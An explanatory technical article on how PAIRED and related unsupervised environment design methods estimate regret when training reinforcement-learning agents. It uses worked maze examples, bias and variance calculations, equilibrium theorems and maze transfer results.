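# Antagonist agents and other estimators of regret in PAIRED-style training

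## Regret and why it has to be estimated

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Agents usually learn in simulators and often fail when conditions differ even slightly from the simulated ones, so the choice of training environments matters. In unsupervised environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning, another program builds the agent's training environments and changes them as the agent improves.

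*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an agent in the environments where it has the most regret, meaning those where its score falls furthest short of the best possible score. Nobody knows the best possible score in most environments of interest, so practical methods use a measurable substitute, and a poor one steers training towards the wrong environments. PAIRED, the algorithm introduced in the same paper, uses the score of a second learning agent, the antagonist. Other methods compare the members of a group of agents, bring in a near-optimal agent, or use the first agent's own record.

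### A maze with parts left open

The main test case of Dennis and colleagues is a maze on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, with walls along the border and 169 tiles inside. The agent can turn or step forward, it sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles, and an episode ends at the goal or when time runs out. The designer fixes these rules but leaves open the positions of the agent, the goal and the inner walls. These positions are free parameters, and an environment that has them is called an underspecified environment. A teacher, which many papers call the adversary, sets the parameters by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. The resulting maze, with every parameter set, is called a level.

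The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action given what it has observed so far. The return of an episode is the sum of the rewards collected, usually with later rewards slightly discounted. In the maze, the only reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T for reaching the goal at step M, out of a limit of T steps. An agent that never reaches the goal gets nothing. The value of a policy π on a level, written V(π), is its average return over many episodes.

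Now take one particular maze. (The figures are invented, but they follow this reward rule, with a limit of 250 steps and no discount.) A wall runs down the middle of the grid with a single gap in it. The agent starts on the left and the goal is on the right. The quickest route through the gap takes 25 actions, for a return of 0.91. The agent in training, the protagonist, finds the gap on half of its attempts and then needs 50 actions. A success gives it 0.82 and a failure 0, so its value on this level is 0.41. Its true regret is

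true regret = max over π∗ of V(π∗) − V(π)

where π∗ ranges over all policies and both values refer to the same level. Here that comes to 0.91 − 0.41 = 0.50. The maximum applies to each level separately, so a different policy may attain it in every maze.

### Choosing the next maze

Suppose a teacher can offer three versions of this maze, which differ only in the dividing wall.

| Version | Best return | Protagonist's value | True regret |
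|---|---|---|---|
| No dividing wall | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Wall with no gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that tries to minimize the protagonist's return, called a minimax adversary, picks the wall with no gap, because only that version brings the value down to 0. The protagonist learns nothing there because every action leads to the same reward of 0. Dennis and colleagues also saw this outside mazes, with a simulated hopping robot whose teacher could apply extra torque to the joints. They capped the teacher's strength at first and raised the cap over 300 training iterations. Once the cap was gone, the return-minimizing teacher held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

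A teacher can also draw the free parameters at random, which is called domain randomization. The numbers in the table then have no effect on its choices, so it is as likely to offer the open maze after the protagonist has mastered it as before. Random draws also seldom produce structured mazes. If 50 walls are placed at random on the free tiles, the probability that they cover all 12 tiles of this dividing wall is about one in five million. In *PAIRED*, their plain-language account of the work, Jaques and Dennis (2021) describe an agent trained on random mazes that could not find the goal in a simple four-room layout, because it had spent too little time around walls of that kind.

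*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) measured how much training on random levels is wasted by sampling levels at random throughout training and recording how often the current agent solved them. The median success rate was 99%, although the mean was only 69%. Very few levels fell between nearly always solved and nearly never solved, the range where an agent has both something to learn and some successes to learn from.

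Researchers usually test these training methods by zero-shot transfer, which measures how well an agent performs on levels it never saw in training, with no further learning. Dennis and colleagues designed several hard mazes by hand for this test. In the Labyrinth, agents trained by domain randomization solved none of the trials, and agents trained by a return-minimizing teacher solved 10%. In another maze, called Maze, neither group solved any.

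A teacher that maximizes true regret picks the version with the gap. The complete wall has zero regret because the best policy also fails there, and 0 − 0 is 0. The open maze has zero regret because the protagonist already does as well as any policy could. An experiment by Rutherford and colleagues on simulated robot navigation shows why the subtraction matters. They scored levels by the agent's failure rate. When they sampled only solvable levels, where failure rate comes close to regret, the score worked as well as the best method they tried. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did poorly because an impossible level has a failure rate of 100%.

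Regret also leads the teacher to present easier levels first. An untrained protagonist that scores 0 everywhere has a regret of 0.96 in the open maze and 0.91 in the maze with the gap, so the teacher starts with the open maze and moves on once the protagonist has learned it. Jaques and Dennis explain that this order depends on rewarding faster solutions more, so that failing an easy maze produces more regret than failing a hard one.

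Dennis and colleagues also argue that minimizing the largest regret can produce a better final policy than training for the average or the worst case. In their first example, policy A scores 75 on all five levels, while each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. If 75 or more counts as success, A never fails, but training for the average selects a rival, which averages 80. In the second example, A scores 0 on both of two levels, while B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Training for the worst case selects A, which never succeeds. Minimizing the largest regret selects the better policy in both examples. Dennis and colleagues prove that it always selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that scores vary less within successes, and within failures, than the gap between the two. The theorem is a reason to favor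 regret, but it does not strictly cover the mazes, because their reward fails the last condition. Successful runs score from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the slowest scores only 0.1 more than a failure.

### Why true regret is out of reach

Anyone can count the 25 actions in the example, and a computer can do the same for small grid mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used a graph algorithm to find the exact best return on every level its teacher considered. Researchers call such a source of correct answers an oracle. This one works because the rules of the maze are simple and fully known. No comparable shortcut exists for a car on a race track, where the best return depends on steering, grip and speed through every bend.

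Without a shortcut, finding the best return on a level means training an agent there until it stops improving, and even then a better policy may still exist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that levels differ in the return they allow. A return of 0.60 may be nearly perfect in a long winding maze and poor in an open one. The teacher would therefore need a separate training run to find the optimal policy for each new level. In one of their settings, Rutherford and colleagues scored 5,000 new levels for every 50 policy updates over a run of 2,250 updates, which comes to 225,000 levels.

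FARR, an earlier method, trains a policy for each level it evaluates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges this impractical for tasks in which learning takes many interactions with the environment. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) still describes exact regret as infeasible for UED in general because it requires the optimal policy.

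### What an estimator has to get right

A teacher uses its regret estimates to compare levels, so their order matters more than their size. If an estimator were 0.1 too low on every level, a teacher that goes by rank would make the same choices as it would with true regret. Errors do harm when they differ between levels. Mead and colleagues single out high scores for unsolvable levels as especially bad, because they bring back the problem with the return-minimizing teacher.

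A regret estimator's errors take two forms, bias and variance. Over many estimates for the same level and protagonist, bias is the difference between the estimator's average and true regret, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average.

The maze with the gap shows both bias and variance. Suppose the teacher knows the best return, 0.91, and lets the protagonist play once. The estimated regret is 0.09 after a success and 0.91 after a failure. These average to the true regret, 0.50, so the estimate is unbiased, but any single estimate is far off. Another level with a true regret of 0.30 and no randomness would rank above this one half the time. Averaging ten attempts cuts the typical error from 0.41 to about 0.13 but takes ten times the compute. If the teacher instead mistakes the best return for 0.82, the average estimate falls to 0.41, and more attempts by the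 protagonist won't correct it.

Noise in the regret estimates does more harm than its size suggests, because the teacher searches for the highest estimates and so tends to select levels on which the protagonist was merely unlucky. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, warns of this and of the reverse error, in which the teacher overlooks levels the protagonist would have learned from.

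Many estimators need fewer episodes because they use the agent's own prediction of the reward still to come. This prediction varies less than the reward from a played-out episode, but it is biased by whatever the agent has wrong about the level. Mead and colleagues describe how relying more on rewards actually collected lowers the bias but raises the variance.

An estimator also has to produce a signal early in training, when agents fail at nearly everything. If it estimates the best return from another inexperienced agent, that agent scores 0 too, and a hard but solvable maze gets the same estimate as an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to PAIRED. For a protagonist that always fails, true regret in the maze with the gap would be 0.91, but the estimate would be 0, so it misses all of it when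 the teacher most needs guidance.

Dennis and colleagues had a related problem with a teacher that filled in the grid tile by tile. Their agents ended up solving mazes whose shortest path averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the teacher placed objects in the usual way. They suspect that an untrained teacher of this type builds mostly impossible mazes. True regret is zero on those, so a better estimator would not have helped; the teacher first has to find some solvable levels by chance.

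More attempts per level reduce noise in the regret estimate, and a longer-trained comparison agent reduces bias, but both use computing time that could have gone into training the protagonist. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still lists bias, high variance and heavy computation as the faults of existing level scores.

The choice of estimator alone can change how well training works, and this is clearest in tasks where the exact best return is known. In one task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests. A rare type had many keys and few chests, and a mouse that had learned to hoard keys did badly on it, so a regret-maximizing teacher should seek it out. The researchers ran the same teacher, which keeps high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them, with two estimators. One used the exact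 best return. The other used the highest return any attempt had yet reached on the level, and because attempts on the rare levels seldom reached a high return by chance, it underestimated regret there. Training with the exact best return was robust at every nonzero frequency of rare levels they tested, while the teacher using the highest return reached so far did worse than domain randomization.

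Even if regret could be estimated perfectly, it might be the wrong target. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes pairs of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require opposite turns. Regret on these mazes stays high whatever the agent learns, so a regret-maximizing teacher keeps choosing them even when the agent could still learn from ordinary mazes. Yuan and colleagues object more broadly that regret measures what an agent could gain in theory, while a teacher should target the agent's actual progress.

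## A worked example: what the gap measures when the antagonist is weak

PAIRED trains two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, on each level its teacher builds and rewards the teacher with the gap, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, call this quantity relative regret, because it compares the protagonist with another learner and not with the best possible policy. If the antagonist played every level perfectly, the gap would equal true regret. For an imperfect antagonist, the definitions alone give the answer. Write V\* for the best return on a level, V(A) for the antagonist's value there and V(P) for the protagonist's. Adding and subtracting V\* gives

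gap = V(A) − V(P) = [V\* − V(P)] − [V\* − V(A)]

or, in words,

gap = protagonist's true regret − antagonist's true regret

So the gap understates the protagonist's regret by the amount of the antagonist's own regret. Regret is never negative, so the gap, averaged over enough episodes, never exceeds the protagonist's true regret. The gap is negative on levels where the protagonist does better than the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried replacing negative gaps with zero, and their best settings in the maze experiments included this cutoff. Sampling noise aside, the cutoff can only bring the estimate closer to true regret.

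A teacher that maximizes the gap therefore looks for levels where the protagonist is weak and the antagonist is strong. It gets little reward for a level where both are weak, even if the protagonist could still improve a lot there.

### Four levels

The returns in this table are invented, and the last three columns follow from them by subtraction.

| Level | Best return | Antagonist | Protagonist | Protagonist's true regret | Antagonist's true regret | Gap |
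|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Suits the antagonist | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A teacher that maximizes true regret would choose the hard level, but one that maximizes the gap chooses the level that suits the antagonist and ranks the hard level last, below even the easy one. The medium level and the level that suits the antagonist both have a true regret of 0.6, so the gap ranks them differently only because the antagonist's skill differs between them.

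The hard level doesn't have the largest gap here because the antagonist falls short of the best return by different amounts on different levels. If it fell short by 0.2 on all four, every gap would be 0.2 below true regret and the hard level would rank first, as it does by true regret. With the other three rows unchanged, the antagonist would have to earn more than 0.55 on the hard level for that level to have the largest gap.

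The decomposition also limits how far the teacher's choice can fall short of the maximum regret. If the teacher picks the level with the largest gap, the shortfall is at most the antagonist's regret on the level where the protagonist's true regret is highest. In the table, that limit is 0.75 and the actual shortfall is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the robustness guarantee for regret-minimizing training weakens in proportion to this shortfall. An antagonist that does poorly on the protagonist's highest-regret level can therefore weaken the guarantee for the trained protagonist.

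### When the error helps and when it harms

Picking the wrong level does not always hurt training. The protagonist scores 0 on the hard level. If it never reaches the goal there, it has no successes to learn from, yet a teacher guided by true regret would keep choosing that level. On the level that suits the antagonist, the protagonist already earns 0.4, and the antagonist has shown that 0.95 is achievable.

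Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task where true regret is a poor objective for the teacher. An agent moves back and forth along a chain of N states and gets a positive reward only at the far end. The teacher can lengthen the chain but cannot make it impossible. The best policy always reaches the end, while an agent exploring at random gets there with a probability that shrinks exponentially as N grows. Each added state raises true regret, so a teacher that maximizes it keeps adding states. Gur and colleagues argue that this could slow learning more than random levels would.

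A weak antagonist changes which level the teacher chooses. In a simplified chain, an agent earns 1 for making N correct moves in a row and 0 otherwise. If the protagonist gets each move right with probability 0.8 and the antagonist with probability 0.9, true regret is 1 − 0.8^N and the gap is 0.9^N − 0.8^N.

| Moves needed | True regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
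| 20 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The gap is largest at six moves. If practice raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the peak moves to 13 moves, so the teacher lengthens the chain as the students improve. In this example, the antagonist's failures on long chains help by keeping the teacher away from levels that neither student could yet learn.

This only works while the antagonist keeps improving. Suppose the protagonist has caught up with the antagonist on all four levels, including the 0.05 on the hard one. Every gap is now 0, so the gaps give the teacher no basis for choosing among levels, although the protagonist's true regret on the hard level is still 0.75. Gur and colleagues warn of this stall, which happens when the antagonist stops improving or settles on a mediocre policy. The teacher also lacks guidance early in training, when both students fail at nearly everything.

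In 2020, a peer reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues wrote that there was little reason to expect the antagonist to be closer to optimal than the protagonist, so the regret estimates should be systematically wrong. The reviewer accepted this as a deliberate choice to produce a curriculum but wanted an analysis of the tension between that aim and accurate regret estimates. The two aims conflict in the four-level example because a better antagonist would make the estimate for the hard level more accurate but would also send the protagonist there before it could score at all.

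Training results from mazes are consistent with a teacher that searches for differences between its students. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* tracked both students' returns over ten PAIRED runs on mazes with up to 25 walls, and reported that the antagonist earned more than the protagonist while the teacher's reward oscillated mildly. The reward fell as the protagonist adapted to the current mazes, then rose when the teacher found new ones that exposed another difference. These returns do not show how far either student was from the best possible play. In car racing, the same search went badly wrong because the teacher produced increasingly simple tracks that still favored the antagonist.

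### Both students must face the same level

The decomposition subtracts two regrets measured against the same best return. If a teacher could give the protagonist one level and the antagonist another, the gap would gain a third term:

gap = protagonist's true regret − antagonist's true regret + (best return on the antagonist's level − best return on the protagonist's level)

If two students played perfectly, one on a level with a maximum return of 0.2 and the other on a level with a maximum of 1.0, the gap between their returns would be 0.8 even though both had zero regret.

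*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a robotics experiment in which something close to this happened. Dennis and colleagues let the teacher change the resistance of a robot's joint during an episode. The teacher appeared to tell the two students apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the antagonist's task easier. Training did not work. The researchers never established how the teacher distinguished them, but one possibility is that the students had begun to move through different states. In the hopping-robot experiment that Dennis and colleagues published, the teacher received only the time step, not the robot's state, and applied the same torques to both students.

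### Scoring the antagonist by its best episode

So far the values have been exact averages. In practice each student plays a few episodes per level, and PAIRED scores the level by the antagonist's best episode minus the protagonist's average episode. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, write the estimate for M episodes by each student as

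estimate = highest of the antagonist's M returns − average of the protagonist's M returns

The two halves treat luck differently, so the estimate is biased relative to the gap. The bias is easy to calculate when a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and both students succeed with the same probability p. Their exact gap is 0. The antagonist fails all M attempts with probability (1 − p)^M, so its best episode is a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. The expected estimate is

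1 − (1 − p)^M − p

With one episode each, the expected estimate is 0. With two, it is 1 − (1 − 2p + p²) − p = p − p² = p(1 − p). This quantity is called learnability, and later methods use it directly as a level score. The table gives the expected estimate for two episodes, for four and in the limit of very many.

| Success rate p | M = 2 | M = 4 | Very large M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
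| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two episodes per student, the estimate is highest on levels that the students solve half the time. With four, it peaks at 0.47, at a success rate of about 0.37. As the number of episodes M grows, the estimate approaches 1 − p for every success rate p above zero, so the highest scores go to levels that the students solve very rarely. Rarely solved levels need more episodes to get close to this limit. At p = 0.01, 100 episodes per student give an expected estimate of only 0.62, compared with a limit of 0.99.

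In a deterministic level, where the same actions always lead to the same result, this bias corrects for a weak antagonist. If the antagonist reaches the goal once, a policy that repeats its actions will reach it every time. Some policy can therefore reliably earn the return of the antagonist's best episode, so that return cannot exceed the best possible return. In the success-or-failure example, the best return in a solvable level is 1, so true regret is 1 − p, which equals the limit for large M.

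The correction also works when the antagonist is weaker than the protagonist. Suppose the antagonist succeeds on 30% of attempts and the protagonist on 50%. The exact gap is −0.2. With four episodes each, the expected estimate is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.5 = 0.26, which is positive, like the true regret of 0.5, but still too low.

Enough episodes could even correct the ranking in the four-level example. Assume that the levels are deterministic and that the antagonist averages 0.05 on the hard level because it earns a return of 0.8 on one attempt in 16. Its expected best return is then 0.18 over four episodes and passes 0.6 by 22 episodes. The estimate can't exceed 0.6 on the level that suits the antagonist, because no episode there earns more than 1.0 and the protagonist averages 0.4. From then on, the hard level ranks first. One successful episode is enough to show that a return of 0.8 is possible on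 the hard level, but the antagonist has to happen to succeed in one of the episodes used for the estimate.

This reasoning fails when rewards are random. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the agent does. Every policy has a value of 0.5, so true regret is 0 and neither student can learn anything. The expected estimate is still 0.25 with two episodes and 0.44 with four, because it uses the antagonist's best episode, which here reflects only luck. With more episodes, the estimate rises towards 0.5. A teacher using four episodes would therefore rate the coin toss above a level on which the antagonist always earned 0.7 and the protagonist always earned 0.3.

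Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best episode also reduced the noise in the teacher's reward. The success-or-failure example shows the same reduction on levels that the antagonist usually solves. With four episodes each and a success rate of 0.8, the best-episode estimate has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the difference between the two students' averages. At a success rate of 0.2, the best-episode estimate is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.53 against 0.28, because a single rare success raises the antagonist's best score from 0 to 1. So the best-episode estimate is noisiest on hard levels, where the correction for a weak antagonist matters most.

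### What holds at equilibrium

Training might still produce a robust protagonist even if the gap ranks levels badly along the way. Dennis and colleagues prove two results about where training could end. Both treat PAIRED as a three-player game in which the teacher and the antagonist try to enlarge the gap and the protagonist tries to shrink it, and both assume a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

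The stronger theorem adds the coordination assumption: the teacher's level and the antagonist's policy must together be the best possible response to the protagonist. If so, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret. (Worst-case regret is a policy's highest true regret on any level.)

Dennis and colleagues prove this by merging the teacher and the antagonist into one player. The merged player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the standard minimax theorem for two-player games applies. The argument can also be written out directly. Let P be the protagonist's policy, T the team's joint choice of level and antagonist, and P′ any other policy the protagonist might have used. Then

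worst-case regret of P = gap(P, T) ≤ gap(P′, T) ≤ worst-case regret of P′

The equality depends on the team coordinating. Its best joint response to P is to choose the level where P has the highest true regret and have the antagonist play that level perfectly, which makes the gap equal to true regret. The next step holds because the protagonist cannot shrink the gap by switching from P to P′. The last step holds because the gap never exceeds true regret.

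The weaker theorem drops the coordination assumption. Under this theorem, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at any Nash equilibrium. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy and bring the gap to 0, so the gap at equilibrium cannot be positive. No other level can have a positive gap either, because the teacher would gain by switching to it.

By the decomposition, the protagonist's true regret is then no higher than the antagonist's on any level. If the antagonist is within 0.1 of the best return on every level, so is the protagonist. If the antagonist earns nothing on some solvable level, the theorem allows the protagonist to earn nothing there too. Dennis and colleagues conclude that a capable antagonist would produce a minimax regret protagonist even without coordination, so strengthening the antagonist could help.

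If the teacher and the antagonist choose independently and still satisfy the coordination assumption, the two theorems together imply that the protagonist has zero regret on every level. The weaker theorem says the gap is at most 0, and the stronger one says it equals the protagonist's worst-case regret. Zero regret is impossible in the pairs of T-shaped mazes that Beukman and colleagues describe, which look alike but require opposite turns. An agent that turns left half the time succeeds half the time in each maze, and no policy does better in both. A coordinated equilibrium exists there only if the teacher and the antagonist randomize together, so that the antagonist always has advance information about which maze is coming, but PAIRED gives the antagonist only the same observations as the protagonist.

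Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Gur and colleagues note in their web-navigation paper that agents learning together by gradient updates often fail to converge, and that without coordination the PAIRED objective pushes the protagonist only to match the antagonist. Strictly, even matching is guaranteed only at equilibrium, so a run in which the antagonist stays ahead has not reached one.

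### An equilibrium without coordination

A game with two levels shows what the coordination assumption rules out. One level is unsolvable, so every policy earns 0 on it, and the other has a best return of 1. Both students currently fail on both levels, and the teacher always chooses the unsolvable one.

This is a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by deviating alone. If the teacher switches to the solvable level, both students fail there and the gap stays at 0. If either student learns to solve the solvable level, it still earns 0, because the teacher never offers that level. The equilibrium also satisfies the weaker theorem, since the protagonist and antagonist perform equally on both levels. Yet the protagonist's worst-case regret is 1, while a policy that solved the solvable level would have a worst-case regret of 0.

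The problem is clear from the gap that the teacher and the antagonist would obtain against this protagonist.

| | Antagonist fails the solvable level | Antagonist solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays the unsolvable level | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher plays the solvable level | 0 | 1 |

Starting from the top left, the players reach the payoff of 1 only if both change strategy at once. They would do so under a joint best response, so the coordination assumption rules out the top-left equilibrium.

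In this version the teacher loses nothing by trying the solvable level, so a little randomness in its choices might be enough to move it off the unsolvable one. Each student would then sometimes see the solvable level and have a reason to learn it. This is harder if the protagonist has a small lead. If the protagonist earns 0.1 on the solvable level and the antagonist earns 0, the teacher gets −0.1 for offering that level and 0 for offering the unsolvable one. The teacher then does better by staying with the unsolvable level, even though the protagonist's true regret on the solvable level is 0.9. Replacing negative gaps with zero would remove the penalty but would not reward the teacher for switching.

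Escaping this trap also depends on the students finding the goal by chance once the level appears. Dennis and colleagues' tile-by-tile maze teacher may have been caught in a practical version of the trap.

Another reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues asked how often the teacher and the antagonist coordinate in practice, and what training conditions that requires. The theorems do not cover this. PAIRED gives the two the same objective but updates them separately, so the algorithm does not search for the kind of joint change that the table shows is needed.

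The difficulty disappears if the teacher can calculate true regret, because it no longer has to wait for an antagonist to improve. In the two-level game, it could switch to the solvable level on its own and earn 1 immediately. Mead and colleagues state the ideal form of the problem as this kind of game, with one teacher and one student. Beukman and colleagues used exact regret in a small experiment with six levels and two actions. Using exact regret amounts to having an antagonist that is perfect on each level and never learns.

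*SPADE* (2026) proves a related result for a game between an agent that designs environments and an agent that learns to solve them. At every equilibrium where neither agent randomizes, a measure called hint-regret is zero and the learner is optimal in every environment. If regret remained in any environment, the designer could earn more by choosing only that one. The proof assumes that a single policy can be optimal in all the environments, and no such policy exists for the paired T-mazes.

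## Letting the better agent be the antagonist: the maze test

The reviewer who expected PAIRED's regret estimates to be systematically wrong also complained that the paper by Dennis and colleagues hardly discussed the many possible ways to train the two students differently. In reply, the researchers promised to test two other estimators. One compares the best agent in a group with the group's average, and the other treats whichever student is currently doing better as the antagonist. The reviewer raised the paper's score because of these experiments and predicted that such choices would matter "potentially in subtle ways".

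Dennis and colleagues worried that a fixed antagonist might get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though much better policies exist. If it did, the levels would stop getting harder once the protagonist caught up. They hoped that letting other agents take over as antagonist would remove this limit.

### From a group of agents to a pair

In the group version, K agents each play one episode on the same level. If their returns are U₁ to U_K, then

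population regret = highest of the K returns − average of the K returns

Three agents that earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give a population regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Dennis and colleagues combined this estimate with a group of teachers and called the method PAIRED Combined PBT, after population-based training. In each episode, one randomly chosen teacher built the level and every agent played it.

Training a whole group is expensive, so they also tried two agents with a single teacher, which they called Flexible PAIRED. The average of two returns lies halfway between them, so the higher one exceeds it by half the difference:

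flexible regret = max(U₁, U₂) − (U₁ + U₂)/2 = |U₁ − U₂|/2

This value is never negative, and it stays the same if the two agents trade places. The returns below are invented.

| Antagonist (if fixed) | Protagonist (if fixed) | Gap | Gap with negatives set to 0 | Flexible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

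The ranking of levels changes because flexible regret treats levels where the protagonist leads differently, as in the second and third rows. The factor of one half does not affect the ranking. The third row is the same case as the two-level game, where a small lead for the protagonist kept the teacher on the unsolvable level. Flexible regret gives the teacher 0.05 for the solvable level and 0 for the unsolvable one, so the teacher has a reason to switch.

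*It Takes Four to Tango* (Du, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) describes another weakness of fixed roles. If the antagonist forgets how to solve a level, the gap on that level shrinks, so the teacher becomes less likely to offer it again even though the antagonist now needs the practice. For example, if both students earned 0.9 and the antagonist then drops to 0.2, the gap falls from 0 to −0.7, while flexible regret rises from 0 to 0.35.

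Flexible regret still does not fully remove the limit on difficulty. Suppose one agent is stuck at a return of 0.4 on a level and the other has learned to earn 0.9, the best possible return. Flexible regret is then 0.25, and the teacher can keep collecting it by offering the same level, even though the better agent has nothing left to learn there and the stuck agent does not improve.

### How noise raises the estimate

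Flexible regret is the same whichever agent does better, so differences due to luck do not cancel out. Suppose two agents have identical policies and each solves a level with probability p, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each plays one episode, their returns differ with probability 2p(1−p), and the estimate is 1/2 whenever they differ. The expected flexible regret is therefore p(1−p), the learnability of the level, even though neither agent is better. With a fixed antagonist and one episode each, the expected gap would be 0.

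If the two agents succeed with different probabilities p and q, and m is the average of the two, the expected value becomes

expected flexible regret = m(1 − m) + (p − q)²/4

The first term is the learnability of the average success rate. The second reflects a real difference between the agents and is usually small. Agents with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give an expected estimate of 0.26, while two agents at 0.5 give 0.25. So when levels end in either success or failure, a teacher that estimates regret from single episodes mostly looks for levels the agents solve about half the time.

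Running more episodes reduces this bias. If the teacher averages four episodes per agent before taking the difference, the expected estimate for two agents at 0.5 is 0.14. With sixteen episodes per agent, it is 0.07.

A larger group increases the bias. For K identical agents with one episode each, the expected population regret is 1 − (1−p)^K − p, the same as for PAIRED's best-episode estimate with K episodes per student.

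| Agents in the group | Highest expected estimate | Success rate at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Like the bias of the best-episode estimate, this one can help on deterministic levels but misleads the teacher where rewards are random.

Group size also matters when the agents really differ. In a group of ten, population regret is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if one agent always solves a level and the rest never do, but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if nine always solve it and one never does. With two agents, a level that only one of them can solve always gives 0.5. A large group therefore steers the teacher towards levels that few of its agents can solve.

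### Weaknesses that every agent shares

Leaving noise aside, subtracting each agent's value from the best possible return gives

population regret = average true regret in the group − lowest true regret in the group

Population regret misses any shortfall that all the agents share. If ten agents each earn 0.2 on a level where the best possible return is 1, population regret is 0, although each agent's true regret is 0.8. A larger group helps only if at least one member does better than the others. The agents train on the same levels, and if they also use the same network and learning algorithm, they may well develop the same habits and blind spots. A fixed antagonist trained alongside the protagonist has the same problem.

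Du and colleagues note that identical students give the teacher no signal, so it has to find useful tasks by random exploration. They also tried training one student instead of two, computing regret as the difference in returns between two of its episodes. In their task, a simulated robot arm throws a ball towards a target chosen by the teacher. The student's success rate rose much more slowly than it did with two separately trained agents. They suspect that two episodes of one agent usually earn similar returns, which gives the teacher little signal. The difference in returns could be positive or negative, so chance differences averaged out to 0 and did not produce the p(1−p) bias of flexible regret. The experiment covered one task with three runs per condition.

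### The maze results

Dennis and colleagues compared both alternatives with the fixed antagonist in their maze environment, using five training runs per method. They tracked the number of walls, the distance to the goal, the length of the shortest path, and how long a path the agents could solve. Both alternatives produced less complex mazes than the fixed antagonist did, and the agents trained with them solved shorter paths.

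Both alternatives also did worse than the fixed antagonist in zero-shot transfer. Agents trained with the fixed antagonist solved 40% of trials in the Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Agents trained with flexible regret or the combined population still solved some trials in these mazes, and they did better overall than agents trained by domain randomization or a return-minimizing teacher.

These percentages come from ten trials for each of five trained agents, so the 18% in Maze is nine successes out of 50. One unusually good or bad training run could shift such a figure by up to 20 percentage points. Dennis and colleagues asked for tests in other domains, and a later test on web pages gave the opposite order.

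### Is lost coordination the reason?

Dennis and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a loss of coordination. Their stronger theorem assumes that the teacher and antagonist coordinate, and they argue that a teacher cannot coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure coordination under any of the three methods. A fixed antagonist does not guarantee coordination, because PAIRED still updates it separately from the teacher.

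Fixed roles could plausibly help. In the settings that worked best for producing complex mazes, both students learned from the maze's own reward, so each tried to reach the goal quickly. Only the teacher's reward distinguished the antagonist from the protagonist. If the roles are fixed, the teacher can keep looking for levels that suit one particular agent, and that agent gets to practise on them. Under flexible regret, the favored agent can change from one level to the next, purely by chance if the two agents are equally good.

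*AI Finds A Way* points out that PAIRED gives the teacher an incentive to help the antagonist. This help can also do harm, as it did in the failed robotics experiment with joint resistance.

The three methods in the maze test also differed in several respects besides the antagonist's role.

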